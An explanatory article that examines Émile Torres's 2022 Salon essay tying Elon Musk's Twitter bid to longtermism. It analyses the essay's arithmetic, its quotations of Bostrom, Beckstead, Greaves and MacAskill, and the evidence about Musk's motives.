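# Émile P. Torres's 2022 Salon essay on Elon Musk, Twitter and longtermism

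## What was the essay responding to, and who wrote it?

On 30 April 2022, five days after Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter, the online magazine Salon published *Elon Musk, Twitter and the future*, an essay by the philosopher and historian Émile P. Torres. Torres argued that Musk's conduct is best explained by longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. According to Torres, Musk believes that the people who might one day live in space vastly outnumber those alive now, so any harm he does today is negligible compared with the good he could do for them. Torres found this motive more worrying than the purchase itself.

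Torres argues that longtermism is a dangerous way to think and that it explains why Musk acts as he does. A reader could accept either claim and reject the other.

### The bid for Twitter

Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, began buying Twitter shares at the end of January 2022. On 26 March he contacted two of the company's directors. According to Twitter's proxy statement for the merger, he said the next day that he was considering joining the board, taking the company private or starting a competitor. On 4 April he disclosed a stake of about 9.2%. The board offered him a seat on condition that he hold no more than 14.9% of the stock, and both sides announced the arrangement on 5 April. On 9 April, before the appointment took effect, Musk told Twitter's chairman and its chief executive that he would not join the board and would make an offer for the whole company.

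On 13 April, Musk offered to buy Twitter for $54.20 a share in cash, 38% above the price just before the public learned of his stake. He called the offer "best and final" in his letter, which is included in *Amendment No. 2 to Schedule 13D/A* (2022), a filing with the US securities regulator. Fortune (2022) reported that at a TED conference the next day, he expressed doubt that he would manage to acquire the company. Twitter's board then adopted a "poison pill", a plan that makes a hostile takeover ruinously expensive by letting other shareholders buy new stock cheaply once one holder's stake passes a set limit.

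The board changed its mind after Musk lined up $46.5 billion in financing. Morris (2022), in *Elon Musk reaches deal to buy Twitter*, reported that the board unanimously accepted his offer on 25 April, at $54.20 a share, or about $44 billion in total. The sale had not closed when Torres's essay appeared. Torres noted hints that it might fall through, and Musk later tried to back out.

### What the press thought Musk wanted

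Torres wrote that "virtually no one in the popular press has gotten the right answer" about Musk's motive, although many explanations had been offered.

Musk's own stated reason for buying Twitter was free speech. In his letter to the board, he said Twitter could be "the platform for free speech around the globe" and that a working democracy needs free speech. The campaign group Index on Censorship broadly accepted this explanation in its 27 April briefing, *Elon Musk's acquisition of Twitter* (2022). It treated free speech as a leading reason for his decision and asked what he meant by it.

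Others doubted that free speech was Musk's motive. Dunn (2022), in *Why Elon Musk desperately wants to own Twitter*, remarked that $46.5 billion was a lot to spend on protecting speech on a single website, and gave a business explanation instead, that Twitter was Musk's "primary means of making money" and he was fighting to control it. Om Malik (2022), a technology writer and investor, held that the bid had "nothing to do with free speech" and little to do with politics. He thought Musk wanted Twitter as a bully pulpit. Social media let a powerful person reach the public without going through journalists, but the platform's owner could cut that person off, as Donald Trump had found. The New Yorker's *Why Would Elon Musk Want to Buy Twitter?* similarly suggested that Musk wanted to keep a channel for influencing huge audiences without interference.

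Jason Goldman, a member of Twitter's founding team and a former director, offered a more political explanation. He told Time that free speech had become an obsession of a mostly white and male tech elite who "would rather go back to the way things were" before their companies' workforces diversified. The Edge Malaysia's *Tech* (2022) raised the possibility that Musk, the richest man in the world, was bored.

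Most of these accounts are compatible with one another and with Torres's. Musk could want a platform nobody can take from him, enjoy owning it, profit from it and also believe that it serves civilisation. Torres partly concedes this, describing Musk in the same essay as an egomaniac who obviously wants power. Torres's distinctive claim is that a longtermist outlook explains Musk's actions "better than any of the alternatives". The essay mentions free speech and power but never discusses Twitter's value to Musk's businesses, the main alternative in Dunn's article.

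### The ideas Torres drew on

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with given resources. A follower with $5,000 to donate might compare charities by deaths prevented per dollar and give to the best one, even if it works on another continent. The movement began around 2009 with global poverty as a central concern. Longtermism became one of its main ideas over the following decade, though many effective altruists still work on poverty or animal welfare.

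The modest form of longtermism is fairly undemanding. Suppose a government can store nuclear waste in two ways. Both are safe for a century, but only one stays sealed for ten thousand years. A longtermist thinks we have a strong reason to pay extra for the longer-lasting one, for the sake of people in the distant future. MacAskill, one of the view's main advocates, illustrates how much of human life may lie ahead with a thought experiment in which the reader lives through every human life in turn, starting with the first *Homo sapiens*. If humanity lasts about a million years, like a typical mammal species, and the population falls to a tenth of its present size, 99.5% of that combined life is still to come.

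Strong longtermism is the more demanding view that effects on the far future matter most when we judge today's choices. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), Torres quotes a passage in which Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suggest that we can often begin evaluating actions by ignoring the first hundred or even thousand years of effects. "Short-run effects act as little more than tie-breakers", they write. If the estimate of far-future effects can be trusted, a strong longtermist will often favour a programme that cures nobody but makes a permanent global disaster very slightly less likely over one that cures a great many people this decade.

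An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently and drastically losing humanity's potential for a good future. A nuclear war that killed everybody would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, even if the population stayed the same size. A nuclear war that killed most people would not be one if the survivors could rebuild.

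The usual argument for giving the far future so much weight combines a view about value with a rule for handling uncertainty. The view is total utilitarianism, which holds that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being, so extra happy lives add value. A total utilitarian prefers twenty people with a well-being of 4 each (a total of 80) to ten people with 5 each (a total of 50), even though each of the twenty is worse off than any of the ten. The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Under this rule, a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people is worth ten lives, so it is better than saving nine for certain.

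The combination has startling results when populations are very large. Greaves and MacAskill suppose that 10^14 people, a hundred trillion, are still to come, and consider an action that lowers the near-term risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8. Since 10^-8 × 10^14 = 10^6, the action is worth as much as saving a million lives. The multiplication is correct, but a critic can dispute the step before it, which counts a future person who would otherwise never exist as a gain of the same kind as a living person saved from death. Someone who rejects that step may still want very much to prevent extinction, because of the people it would kill, but would not credit the action with the value of saving a million lives.

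Some of the largest future populations in longtermist estimates depend on transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to surpass present human biological limits. A brain implant that gave someone a better memory than any human has ever had would do this, whereas a hearing implant that restores ordinary hearing is medicine. Moving a mind into a computer would go further still. Torres's figure of 10^58 future people, taken from Nick Bostrom, is a count of minds living in computer simulations.

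Five philosophers recur in Torres's argument (their posts are as of 2021):

- Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford three years later and wrote *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of very capable machines that Musk endorsed.
- William MacAskill, also at Oxford, is a cofounder of effective altruism.
- Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher, wrote the standard academic case for strong longtermism with MacAskill.
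- Toby Ord, of the Future of Humanity Institute, founded the giving pledge organisation Giving What We Can and wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risk.
- Nick Beckstead wrote a 2013 doctoral dissertation on the overwhelming importance of the far future, and later oversaw tens of millions of dollars in grants to Bostrom's institute.

### From longtermist to critic

Torres knew this subject as an insider. In 2017 they published *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing*, an introduction to existential risks, and when the essay appeared in April 2022 they were finishing a history of the idea of human extinction. In *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023), the magazine Current Affairs introduced them as a prominent public critic of both movements.

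The change was public by 2021. Torres, who then published as Phil Torres, wrote a "minibook" on whether the great tragedies of history were "mere ripples", a phrase of Bostrom's. Haydn Belfield replied from within effective altruism in *Response to Phil Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*. He granted that many of the criticisms of Bostrom were valid, but argued that newer versions of longtermism, above all Ord's, do not face the same problems. This distinction matters for Torres's later essays because they quote Bostrom heavily and treat longtermism as one doctrine.

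The Current Affairs essay of July 2021 starts with a puzzling remark by Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype and a funder of research on existential risk, who had told an interviewer that climate change would not be an existential risk without a "runaway" scenario. Torres considers the cynical explanation, that a very rich man expects to escape the damage, but sets it aside for what they call a deeper reason, longtermism. They imagine a choice between lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty and benefiting a minute fraction (10^-13) of the 10^23 people who might live if humanity colonised the surrounding galaxies. That fraction is ten billion people, so a longtermist must choose them. By the same reasoning, a century or two of climate damage hardly matters. Torres illustrates this with Ord's estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe, which are 1 in 1,000 from climate change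 and 1 in 10 from superintelligent machines.

Torres worries that a political leader who believed a tiny reduction in existential risk was worth billions of present lives could justify almost any atrocity. The Swedish scholar Olle Häggström shares this worry. Torres says they came to see longtermism as immensely dangerous partly because it makes light of past horrors and provides a "moral excuse" for future ones.

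In the same essay, Torres says that we ought to care about people equally whenever they live, and that we should make sacrifices for generations thousands of years away. Torres and MacAskill agree on this. They disagree about whether we also have a duty to bring enormous numbers of new people into existence, and about what Torres takes humanity's "potential" to consist of: settling space, becoming posthuman and filling computers with digital minds. So their disagreement is mostly about total utilitarianism and transhumanism, and much less about the long term itself.

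Torres made the case to a wider public in October 2021 with "Against longtermism", an essay in the online magazine Aeon. A thread on the discussion site MetaFilter, *mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life* (2021), introduced the essay with a passage about Torres's own change of mind. Torres describes themself there as a former longtermist who had written a book defending the general idea, but had since come to see it as "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". In the essay, Torres repeated the charge that longtermists play down climate change and added a strong claim about how influential the view had already become.

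Much of the April essay comes from these two pieces. Its closing block quotation, which calls longtermism "akin to a secular religion built around the worship of 'future value'", is from Current Affairs, as is the label "father of Longtermism" for Bostrom, which appears in quotation marks in Salon. Bostrom's "mere ripples" and "feel-good projects", Ord's "vast and glorious" potential and Beckstead's passage on saving lives in rich and poor countries had also appeared in Current Affairs, and Torres repeats the calculation about present and future people with a larger population. The description of longtermism as "one of the most influential ideologies" that few outsiders have heard of comes from Aeon, though Torres wrote there that it "might be" one of them, and in Salon they recall having said that it is.

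Musk had already appeared in the Current Affairs essay as an admirer of Bostrom, as a donor of $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a longtermist organisation that Tallinn cofounded, and as another wealthy technology founder whose worry about carbon dioxide is mainly about a runaway scenario. The April essay gives Musk the role Tallinn had in the earlier one, and its new part is an explanation of why he wanted Twitter. Its moral case was nine months old, and longtermists had already answered it at length, objecting to selective quotation and to what Torres said about climate change, humanity's "potential" and the choice between causes.

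## How does the essay reason, and does it represent its sources fairly?

Torres does not number the argument, but it breaks down into seven steps. The moral argument takes up four of them:

1. If humanity survives the next few centuries and settles space, the number of future people could be enormous. Torres gives a figure of 10^58 from Bostrom, and one of 10^45 for the Milky Way alone from Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*.
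2. Morality is a matter of maximising, and the thing to maximise is the number of happy people.
3. An action that benefits even a minute fraction of those future people therefore does more good than anything we could do for the 8 billion alive today.
4. So we should help living people only as far as this helps to bring the future about, and any harm we do them is trivial beside the good to come.

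The inference about Musk begins here:

5. Musk's projects and donations fit this outlook. He wants to settle Mars, connect brains to computers, prevent runaway climate change and stop the population from collapsing, and he has given millions to organisations that study existential risk.
6. He said that buying Twitter was about "the future of civilization".
7. Longtermism therefore explains the bid better than any rival account.

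Torres presents the moral argument as a description of how longtermists think, without endorsing it, and objects that people who think this way will excuse terrible things. The objection therefore depends heavily on whether the description is accurate. Even if it is, the inference about Musk could fail, because someone can want a city on Mars without having estimated how many people will live in the galaxy.

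### The numbers

Torres imagines doing something today that benefits 10^-45 per cent of 10^58 future people, and writes the percentage out in full, with 45 decimal places. One per cent is 10^-2, so the fraction is 10^-47, and 10^-47 × 10^58 = 10^11, or 100 billion people. Salon printed 10 trillion (10^13), a hundred times too many, which is what you get if you ignore the percent sign and multiply 10^-45 by 10^58.

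The slip doesn't weaken the argument, because a hundred billion is still more than twelve times the present population, and Torres chose the percentage only as an illustration.

A more serious problem is that the sum rests on the assumption that you can do something today that benefits all these people. The difficult part is working out whether anyone can, with what probability and at what cost, and Greaves and MacAskill spend much of their paper on it. They discuss the worry that the effects of our actions fade with time until nothing predictable is left, and accept that this is true of some decisions.

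Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 10^45 people comes from the largest of six scenarios in their paper and is not a prediction. In that scenario, digital minds fill the Milky Way for 10^11 centuries at 10^34 lives per century. Their main estimate of the expected number of future beings is 10^24, although they think the true figure should be substantially higher. They also try a low estimate of 10^18 and a "restricted" one of 10^14, which gives no weight to space settlement or digital minds. For each estimate, they calculate how many lives $100 would save in expectation and compare the result with malaria bednets, their benchmark for helping people now, which save about 0.025 lives per $100.

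| Use of $100 | 10^24 future beings | 10^18 | 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 lives | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the restricted estimate of 10^14 future lives, asteroid detection does far worse than bednets and pandemic spending does slightly worse. AI safety still beats bednets by a factor of 4,000, but Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard quantitative evidence for it. They assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1%, and that spending $1 billion would prevent one such catastrophe in a hundred. Each $100 then reduces the risk by 10^-12, which, multiplied by 10^14 lives, comes to 100 lives. Someone who rules out both space settlement and digital minds can therefore still make the argument, but only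 by relying on a guess about AI. Ruling out digital minds alone leaves the estimate of 10^18, on which all three kinds of spending beat bednets.

Torres could have pressed much harder on probability. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, but taking it almost certainly means a thousand people die for nothing. Philosophers call a theory that requires such gambles "fanatical". Greaves and MacAskill count this problem among the most plausible ways for their case to fail. They tentatively conclude that it survives, because a whole society can change the odds of catastrophe by much more than one in a million. They are less sure about individuals, because a $10,000 donation might change the odds by one in ten billion. Beckstead (2013),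 in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, calls the problem a paradox and says he has no solution. Torres mentions none of this and takes the benefit to future people as given.

### Do people alive today count?

Torres compares longtermists to corporations that look after their employees' mental health because healthy workers are more productive. On Torres's account, longtermists would help living people only to ensure that future people come to exist.

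This is wrong even about total utilitarians, who are the best target for it. A company that cares only about profit gives an employee's happiness no value of its own, whereas a total utilitarian values it as much as anybody else's. That is why bednets can appear in the comparison above. Living people lose that comparison because there are so few of them. Valuing their happiness equally may be little comfort to someone who goes without a bednet, but it means a total utilitarian wants us to help living people whenever we can do so without making the future worse.

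Torres is more accurate in writing that Greaves and MacAskill tell us to look past immediate effects. In the September 2019 version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill hedged their advice to ignore the first 100 or even 1,000 years with the words "in the first instance" and "often". Torres drops the hedges but gets the main idea right. Greaves and MacAskill are more careful in the June 2021 version, where they apply the claim to the most important decisions, such as how to spend money not tied to a particular cause or which career to choose, rather than to a "wide class" of decisions. They add that they do not consider the available near-term benefits small in absolute terms. Torres seems to have combined the two versions, since the 10^45 figure is in the 2021 text and the 1,000 years are in the 2019 one.

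Torres also calls longtermist morality a numbers game, "basically ethics as capitalism". Greaves and MacAskill deny that their argument depends on total utilitarianism. They argue that even people who believe in moral rules should put the far future first when the stakes are very high, doing so breaks no serious rule and the personal sacrifice is fairly minor. In *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, Heikkinen (2022) disagrees, arguing that strong longtermism is incompatible with moral views on which tiny benefits to a great many people can never add up to outweigh a large benefit to one person.

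Greaves and MacAskill reply that such views would rule out too many duties. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could hardly change any other individual's prospects, but may still have had a duty to fight. They concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people, and that this difference may matter. Torres's complaint about adding people up therefore has some support among philosophers, though the comparison with capitalism does not strengthen it.

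### The quotations

Two replies to Torres's earlier writings are relevant to the quotations in the Salon essay. Haydn Belfield's responds to the minibook, and a longer one on the Effective Altruism Forum responds to the essays in Current Affairs and Aeon. Many of their points still apply because Torres reused so much of that material in Salon.

According to Torres, Bostrom used the phrase "mere ripples" for history's worst atrocities, including the Second World War and the Holocaust. The phrase comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which does not mention the Holocaust. Its list of disasters includes both world wars but otherwise consists mostly of accidents, natural disasters and diseases, from car crashes to the black plague. Bostrom is explaining why humanity has no experience of dealing with threats to its existence. The sentence with that phrase begins by acknowledging that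 such events are tragic for the people immediately affected, which Torres leaves out. Slightly earlier, Bostrom says that a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be "extremely horrible", and that calling a disaster endurable does not make it acceptable.

Still, readers would naturally take "World War II" to include the Holocaust. Bostrom sounds less callous in context, but he did write that these events had not "significantly affected the total amount of human suffering or happiness".

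Torres quotes Bostrom, from a paper he published in 2013, as saying that altruism is too scarce to "fritter" away on "feel-good projects". The examples that follow, outside the quotation marks, are Torres's: helping the poor, solving world hunger, LGBTQ rights, women's equality, fighting racism, and ending factory farming. A careful reader can see this, but a display line elsewhere on the Salon page attributes a shorter version of the list to "leading longtermists".

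Torres's claim has some basis as a guess about what longtermists would rank lower. Beckstead writes that he now considers reducing suffering on factory farms much less important, relative to other things, than he used to. But Bostrom's advice to concentrate on existential risk was a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole, and not all longtermists accept it. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that we can influence the long-term future in many other ways, so following the rule can even do harm.

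Torres made the largest cut in the passage from Beckstead's dissertation. Beckstead says that saving lives in poor countries may have smaller "ripple effects" than saving lives in rich ones, because rich countries innovate more and their workers are more productive. Torres then inserts "[Consequently,]" and skips to Beckstead's conclusion that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important, other things being equal. The inserted word replaces a sentence in which Beckstead says that the two are about equally important by ordinary humanitarian standards. Beckstead began his conclusion with "But" because he was departing from those standards, and the edit makes it look like a routine deduction.

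Torres's cut does not reverse Beckstead's meaning, and the full passage is arguably more startling, because Beckstead knows what he is giving up. Torres's summary, that it "makes sense to prioritize" people in rich countries, is more misleading. Beckstead compares the value of saving lives with other things equal, but the costs differ. If bednets save a life for $4,000 and saving one in a rich country costs $400,000, the second life's ripple effects would have to be large enough for saving it to do more than a hundred times as much good. Beckstead also says that he is discussing only consequences, that he is setting aside justice and special obligations, and that he is not very confident in his thesis. Someone who finds it ugly to value a life partly by its economic output can still object to the passage with these qualifications in view.

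Finally, Torres says Bostrom suggested in 2019 that we should "seriously consider" an invasive global surveillance system to protect civilisation from terrorists. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the paper Torres refers to, Bostrom asks what would follow if some discovery made it easy for almost anyone to cause mass destruction. He argues that a general ability to stabilise such a world would require much stronger preventive policing and global governance. Torres's summary is fair, except that it omits the condition that such a discovery has been made. Belfield replied that longtermists can reject the proposal because the main threats come from states and large companies, and surveillance of individuals would do little to reduce those threats.

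### What is an existential risk?

Torres defines an existential risk as "any event that would prevent humanity from completely subjugating nature and maximizing economic productivity". The usual definition, which is Bostrom's, covers extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of potential. A reader who knew only Torres's definition might not realise that the main example is human extinction.

Torres's wording does come from Bostrom, though. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity survives but never reaches "technological maturity", by which he means close to the greatest feasible control over nature and economic productivity. The earlier paper has a similar category, "crunches", in which human life continues but can never develop into "posthumanity". By Bostrom's classification, it would be an existential catastrophe if a peaceful, contented population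 lived on Earth for a billion years but had permanently lost the ability to become anything else. Most people would not call that a catastrophe, and Torres is right to find the classification revealing.

Even so, the definition in Salon does not accurately describe Bostrom's view. Bostrom also includes "whimpers", in which a posthuman civilisation arises but gradually loses everything we value. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of a dictator who hands power to a superintelligent machine, which then settles the stars and rules a huge population for ever. Because such a civilisation could have complete control over nature and an enormous economy, Torres's definition would not count it as a catastrophe, but Bostrom's would if little of value were left.

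Belfield answered a version of this criticism by pointing to Ord, who defines existential risk by the loss of humanity's potential and wants a "long reflection" in which humanity decides what to do with that potential. If people decided after that reflection never to leave Earth or alter their bodies, longtermists would not have to call that choice a catastrophe. This reply answers the criticism as it applies to Ord's view, but not as it applies to Bostrom's "crunches".

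### Thiel's membership and Musk's gifts

Torres writes that longtermism has a large following in the rationalist community, a movement centred on the website LessWrong and devoted to clearer reasoning. Torres calls the investor Peter Thiel the community's "most high-profile member" but offers no support for this in the text, and the claim remains unconfirmed. The rest of the argument does not depend on it.

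Torres cites Musk's donations as part of the evidence that he is a longtermist. Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, and Torres says he gave "similar sums" to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Torres gives no amount or date for either of these gifts, and both are unconfirmed. Without them, the evidence from donations is limited to one organisation.

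### Do the ends justify the means?

Torres lists some of Musk's worst behaviour, including misogynistic jokes, false accusations of paedophilia and misinformation about COVID, and says that this makes "perfect sense" in light of longtermism. Torres writes that "the ends justify the means, in this calculus", and that someone could therefore be the worst person in the world during their lifetime and still turn out to be the best who ever lived.

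Longtermism does not entail that atrocities are justified if they benefit the long-term future. Greaves and MacAskill consider this objection and reject it. They think prohibitions on very serious wrongs are close to absolute, and that there will almost always be another way to achieve a similar amount of long-term good. They use the example of the guillotine, and say that liberal democracy could have come to France without the Terror.

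Their answer is only partly reassuring. The prohibitions come from other parts of morality, and a longtermist who does not believe in them has only the prediction that a harmless alternative will usually be available. Torres's earlier worry about political leaders therefore still applies to a ruler who is convinced that no such alternative exists and who accepts no limits on pursuing a good enough outcome. Belfield says that this is an old objection to every form of consequentialism (the view that only outcomes determine what is right), and that longtermists need not be consequentialists. Both points are correct, but the danger remains with longtermists who are consequentialists, and the size of the numbers in their calculations makes it worse.

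Musk's conduct is a poor example of this danger because most of it is not a means to anything. A doctor who saves a thousand patients and defrauds one has done more good than harm, but even the strictest utilitarian would condemn the fraud, because the doctor could have saved the thousand without it. Likewise, Musk can try to reach Mars without calling anyone a paedophile. Torres confuses the claim that a good end can justify a harmful means with the claim that a large enough achievement cancels unrelated wrongs, and longtermism does not support the second claim.

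Longtermism could explain everything Musk does only if it also applied to nearly every choice a person makes. Greaves and Tarsney argue in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view, and they reach no firm conclusion about whether the wider form is more plausible.

The bid for Twitter is a better candidate, since it is a decision about spending a very large sum of money. But longtermism does not obviously recommend it. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion of well-chosen spending on AI safety would prevent catastrophe in at least 1% of the cases where AI would otherwise cause one. Somebody who accepted that estimate would need an unusually good reason to spend $44 billion on a social network instead.

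## Was longtermism Musk's reason for bidding?

Musk may have believed he had such a reason. For Torres to be right about that, four things must be true of him:

- He cares whether humanity survives in the long run.
- He admires longtermist writing.
- He accepts the moral theory behind it, on which the enormous number of possible future people outweighs everyone alive today.
- That theory led him to bid for Twitter.

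Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the next. Many people want humanity to survive without having counted future people, and many readers praise a book without changing what they do. Torres could not have known what Musk would say after April 2022, and any reason Musk gave later may be one he thought of after bidding.

### Before the essay

Musk's concern for human survival long predates the bid. According to a 2025 article in the Deccan Herald, he gave $5,000 to the Mars Society in 2001 and started SpaceX the following year. In a 2017 email to a Tesla lawyer, which came out in litigation over his pay, he wrote that he wanted the extra money to put as much as possible toward "minimizing existential risk" by spending it on Mars. He was already using Bostrom's term in private by then, though he had some incentive to sound noble when defending a $55.8 billion pay package.

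Musk also knew effective altruists personally. The New York Times' *How a Scottish Moral Philosopher Got Elon Musk's Number* reports that he met MacAskill in 2015 at an effective altruism conference, where Musk spoke on a panel about the risks of AI. Igor Kurganov, a professional poker player and effective altruist, later advised him briefly on philanthropy. According to the Deccan Herald, some of Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute went on to help fund Bostrom's institute at Oxford. This may be why Torres reports a separate gift.

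None of this is about Twitter. The best evidence Torres had about the bid was Musk's TED interview of 14 April, in which he connected the purchase with the future of civilisation. He gave the interview the day after making the offer, so this is unlikely to be an explanation he made up much later. But Musk talks like this about many things, so the remark is weak evidence about his moral theory. In August 2024 he explained his support for Donald Trump by saying that civilisation had reached a "fork in the road", and in 2025 he told a crowd in Wisconsin that an election for the state's Supreme Court would affect "the entire destiny of humanity".

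Other people with no evident interest in longtermism described the deal in similar terms. Musk's text messages became public in September 2022 during a lawsuit over the purchase. *Elon Musk's texts reveal the billionaires, CEOs and celebrities who urged him* (Gordon, 2022) covers the main correspondents. Jack Dorsey, Twitter's cofounder, called the deal "too critical to humanity" to fail. On 29 March, Mathias Döpfner, head of the German publisher Axel Springer, suggested that Musk buy Twitter and turn it into a platform for free speech, which he said would be "a real contribution to democracy".

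Fortune (2022) reported that Musk's former wife, the actress Talulah Riley, had made an earlier suggestion on 23 March, when she asked him to buy Twitter and delete it. She was angry that Twitter had suspended a satirical site, and she begged him to do something about "woke-ism". Musk answered that he might buy it and make it support free speech properly. In other messages that spring, he complained about spam, fake accounts, slow management and too many staff.

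These texts favour the ordinary explanations, but they are incomplete. Gordon warns that Musk may have continued some of the conversations elsewhere and that many of the texts just arrange phone calls. Twitter's lawyers, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz (2022), complained that Musk had handed over no texts for 7 to 11 May. Texts from those days would be more relevant to why he changed his mind than to why he bid.

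### MacAskill's introduction

The texts do include one longtermist, MacAskill, who wrote to Musk on 29 March on behalf of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a major donor to longtermist causes. MacAskill said Bankman-Fried had long been potentially interested in buying Twitter and "making it better for the world", and that the two men might do it together.

Musk asked whether Bankman-Fried had "huge amounts of money". MacAskill put Bankman-Fried's fortune at $24 billion and passed on Bankman-Fried's estimate of what he could contribute. According to Axios' *Inside Sam Bankman-Fried's flirtation with Elon Musk and Twitter*, $1 billion to $3 billion would be easy and up to $8 billion was possible without outside financing. MacAskill added that $8 billion to $15 billion might be possible with outside financing. Musk then asked whether MacAskill vouched for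 Bankman-Fried. "Very much so!" MacAskill replied, describing him as "very dedicated to making the long-term future of humanity go well". Musk agreed to an introduction.

On 25 April a banker at Morgan Stanley told Musk that Bankman-Fried could put in $5 billion and would handle the engineering for a version of Twitter that used blockchain, the shared ledger behind cryptocurrencies. Musk marked the message with a thumbs-down. He said he would talk as long as he did not have to have a "laborious blockchain debate", and asked whether Bankman-Fried really had $3 billion in cash. The two men eventually spoke by phone, Axios reported, and afterwards Bankman-Fried told Musk he was no longer interested. He explained to The New York Times that he didn't know exactly what Musk's goals for Twitter were.

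That is an odd thing for Bankman-Fried to say if the goals were longtermist, because he was giving tens of millions of dollars to longtermist causes and would presumably have recognised a longtermist plan. He may have had other reasons for pulling out, since cryptocurrency prices crashed in the following months.

The exchange shows that a longtermist took an interest in Musk's deal, but not that longtermism motivated Musk, who had contacted two Twitter directors three days before MacAskill wrote. MacAskill brought up the long-term future, while Musk asked about money and trust. Bankman-Fried was also one of many potential investors, as his name is one of 128 entries on a list Musk's lawyers gave the court of investors Morgan Stanley had approached for Musk. Torres could conclude from the texts, at most, that MacAskill expected a commitment to the long-term future to count in Bankman-Fried's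 favour with Musk.

They do help Torres in one way, because if a leading longtermist thought Twitter might be worth billions, buying it was at least not absurd by longtermist standards. Effective altruists argued about this in November 2022, after FTX collapsed, in a forum thread called *Will MacAskill's role in connecting SBF to Elon Musk*. Some could think of no good reason to buy Twitter with money meant for charity. Others suggested that a better-run Twitter could improve public debate, for instance by recommending content that users would, on reflection, want to see, or get people to take the next pandemic seriously while it was still small. One commenter first suspected a plan to spread the movement's values, then decided that the purchase could make sense, partly because a profitable investment would do good at no net cost.

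### Praise for Bostrom and MacAskill

Musk's clearest praise for longtermist writing came after the essay. On 24 May 2022 he reposted a tweet in which another user linked to Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" and called it "Likely the most important paper ever written".

Bostrom's paper begins with what we lose by delaying space settlement. Advanced technology could support a vast population around the stars in our part of the universe, and until we settle there, the starlight goes to waste. Even counting only biological humans, Bostrom estimates that we lose more than 10 trillion potential lives for every second we wait. This sounds like an argument for hurrying, and the Deccan Herald presents it as one.

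Bostrom concludes, however, that a utilitarian should care far more about safety than about speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas anything we do now would speed up or delay settlement by years or perhaps decades. Suppose a settled universe would flourish for a billion years. Adding one percentage point to the chance that we ever settle it is then worth 1% of a billion years, or ten million years of flourishing, so a utilitarian should accept a delay of almost that long in exchange.

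Musk's argument for settling Mars is consistent with Bostrom's conclusion, because he wants speed for the sake of safety. In February 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that a Mars settlement must become self-sufficient before a nuclear war, a meteor or a slow decline ends civilisation on Earth, and called this "a race against time". But reposting a tweet takes little effort, and someone else wrote the superlative. The repost is good evidence that Musk admired the paper, but only weak evidence that he accepted its utilitarian premises.

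Musk's remark about MacAskill is stronger evidence. In August 2022 he shared the announcement of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* and wrote that it was "a close match for my philosophy". If we take that at face value, Musk is some sort of longtermist. But the book's main claim is the modest form of longtermism. Torres attributes to Musk the much more extreme belief that harm to living people hardly counts, and Musk could agree with the whole book without believing that.

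According to The New York Times, MacAskill replied to the compliment with a detailed thread, agreeing with Musk on some points and disagreeing on many, including whether to settle space in the near term. This is hard to dismiss as an attempt to save face, because MacAskill had good reason to welcome Musk, who was worth about $220 billion and could have made effective altruism the leading movement in philanthropy on his own.

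### The "woke mind virus" and Mars

The best evidence for Torres's claim about Twitter appeared after Musk bought it. Musk told his biographer, Walter Isaacson, that a "woke mind virus" had infected American society, and that unless somebody stopped it, civilisation would "never become multiplanetary". CJR's *Elon Musk wants to blame someone else for Twitter's decline* (2023) describes this as part of his explanation for wanting the company. In a later post, Musk wrote that social media, and Twitter above all, had been "eroding civilization", and that if civilisation collapsed before Mars could sustain itself, human consciousness would be gone and nothing else would matter.

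Musk gave Joe Rogan a similar account in October 2023. NBC DFW's *Elon Musk told Joe Rogan he bought Twitter* reports that he said he had worried Twitter was having a "corrosive effect on civilization". He said that a philosophy that would normally have stayed in one corner of the world had acquired a technological weapon to spread itself, and that people could see the results by walking around downtown San Francisco. He agreed with Rogan that the philosophy was a "death cult" and called its followers "extinctionists".

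Together, these remarks form an argument that Twitter spreads a destructive ideology, that this ideology weakens civilisation, that a weakened civilisation will never reach Mars, and that humanity will therefore eventually die out on Earth. Each step is doubtful, but anyone who believed them all would have had a reason based on existential risk to buy Twitter. On this evidence, Torres was closer to the truth than a critic in April 2022 might have guessed.

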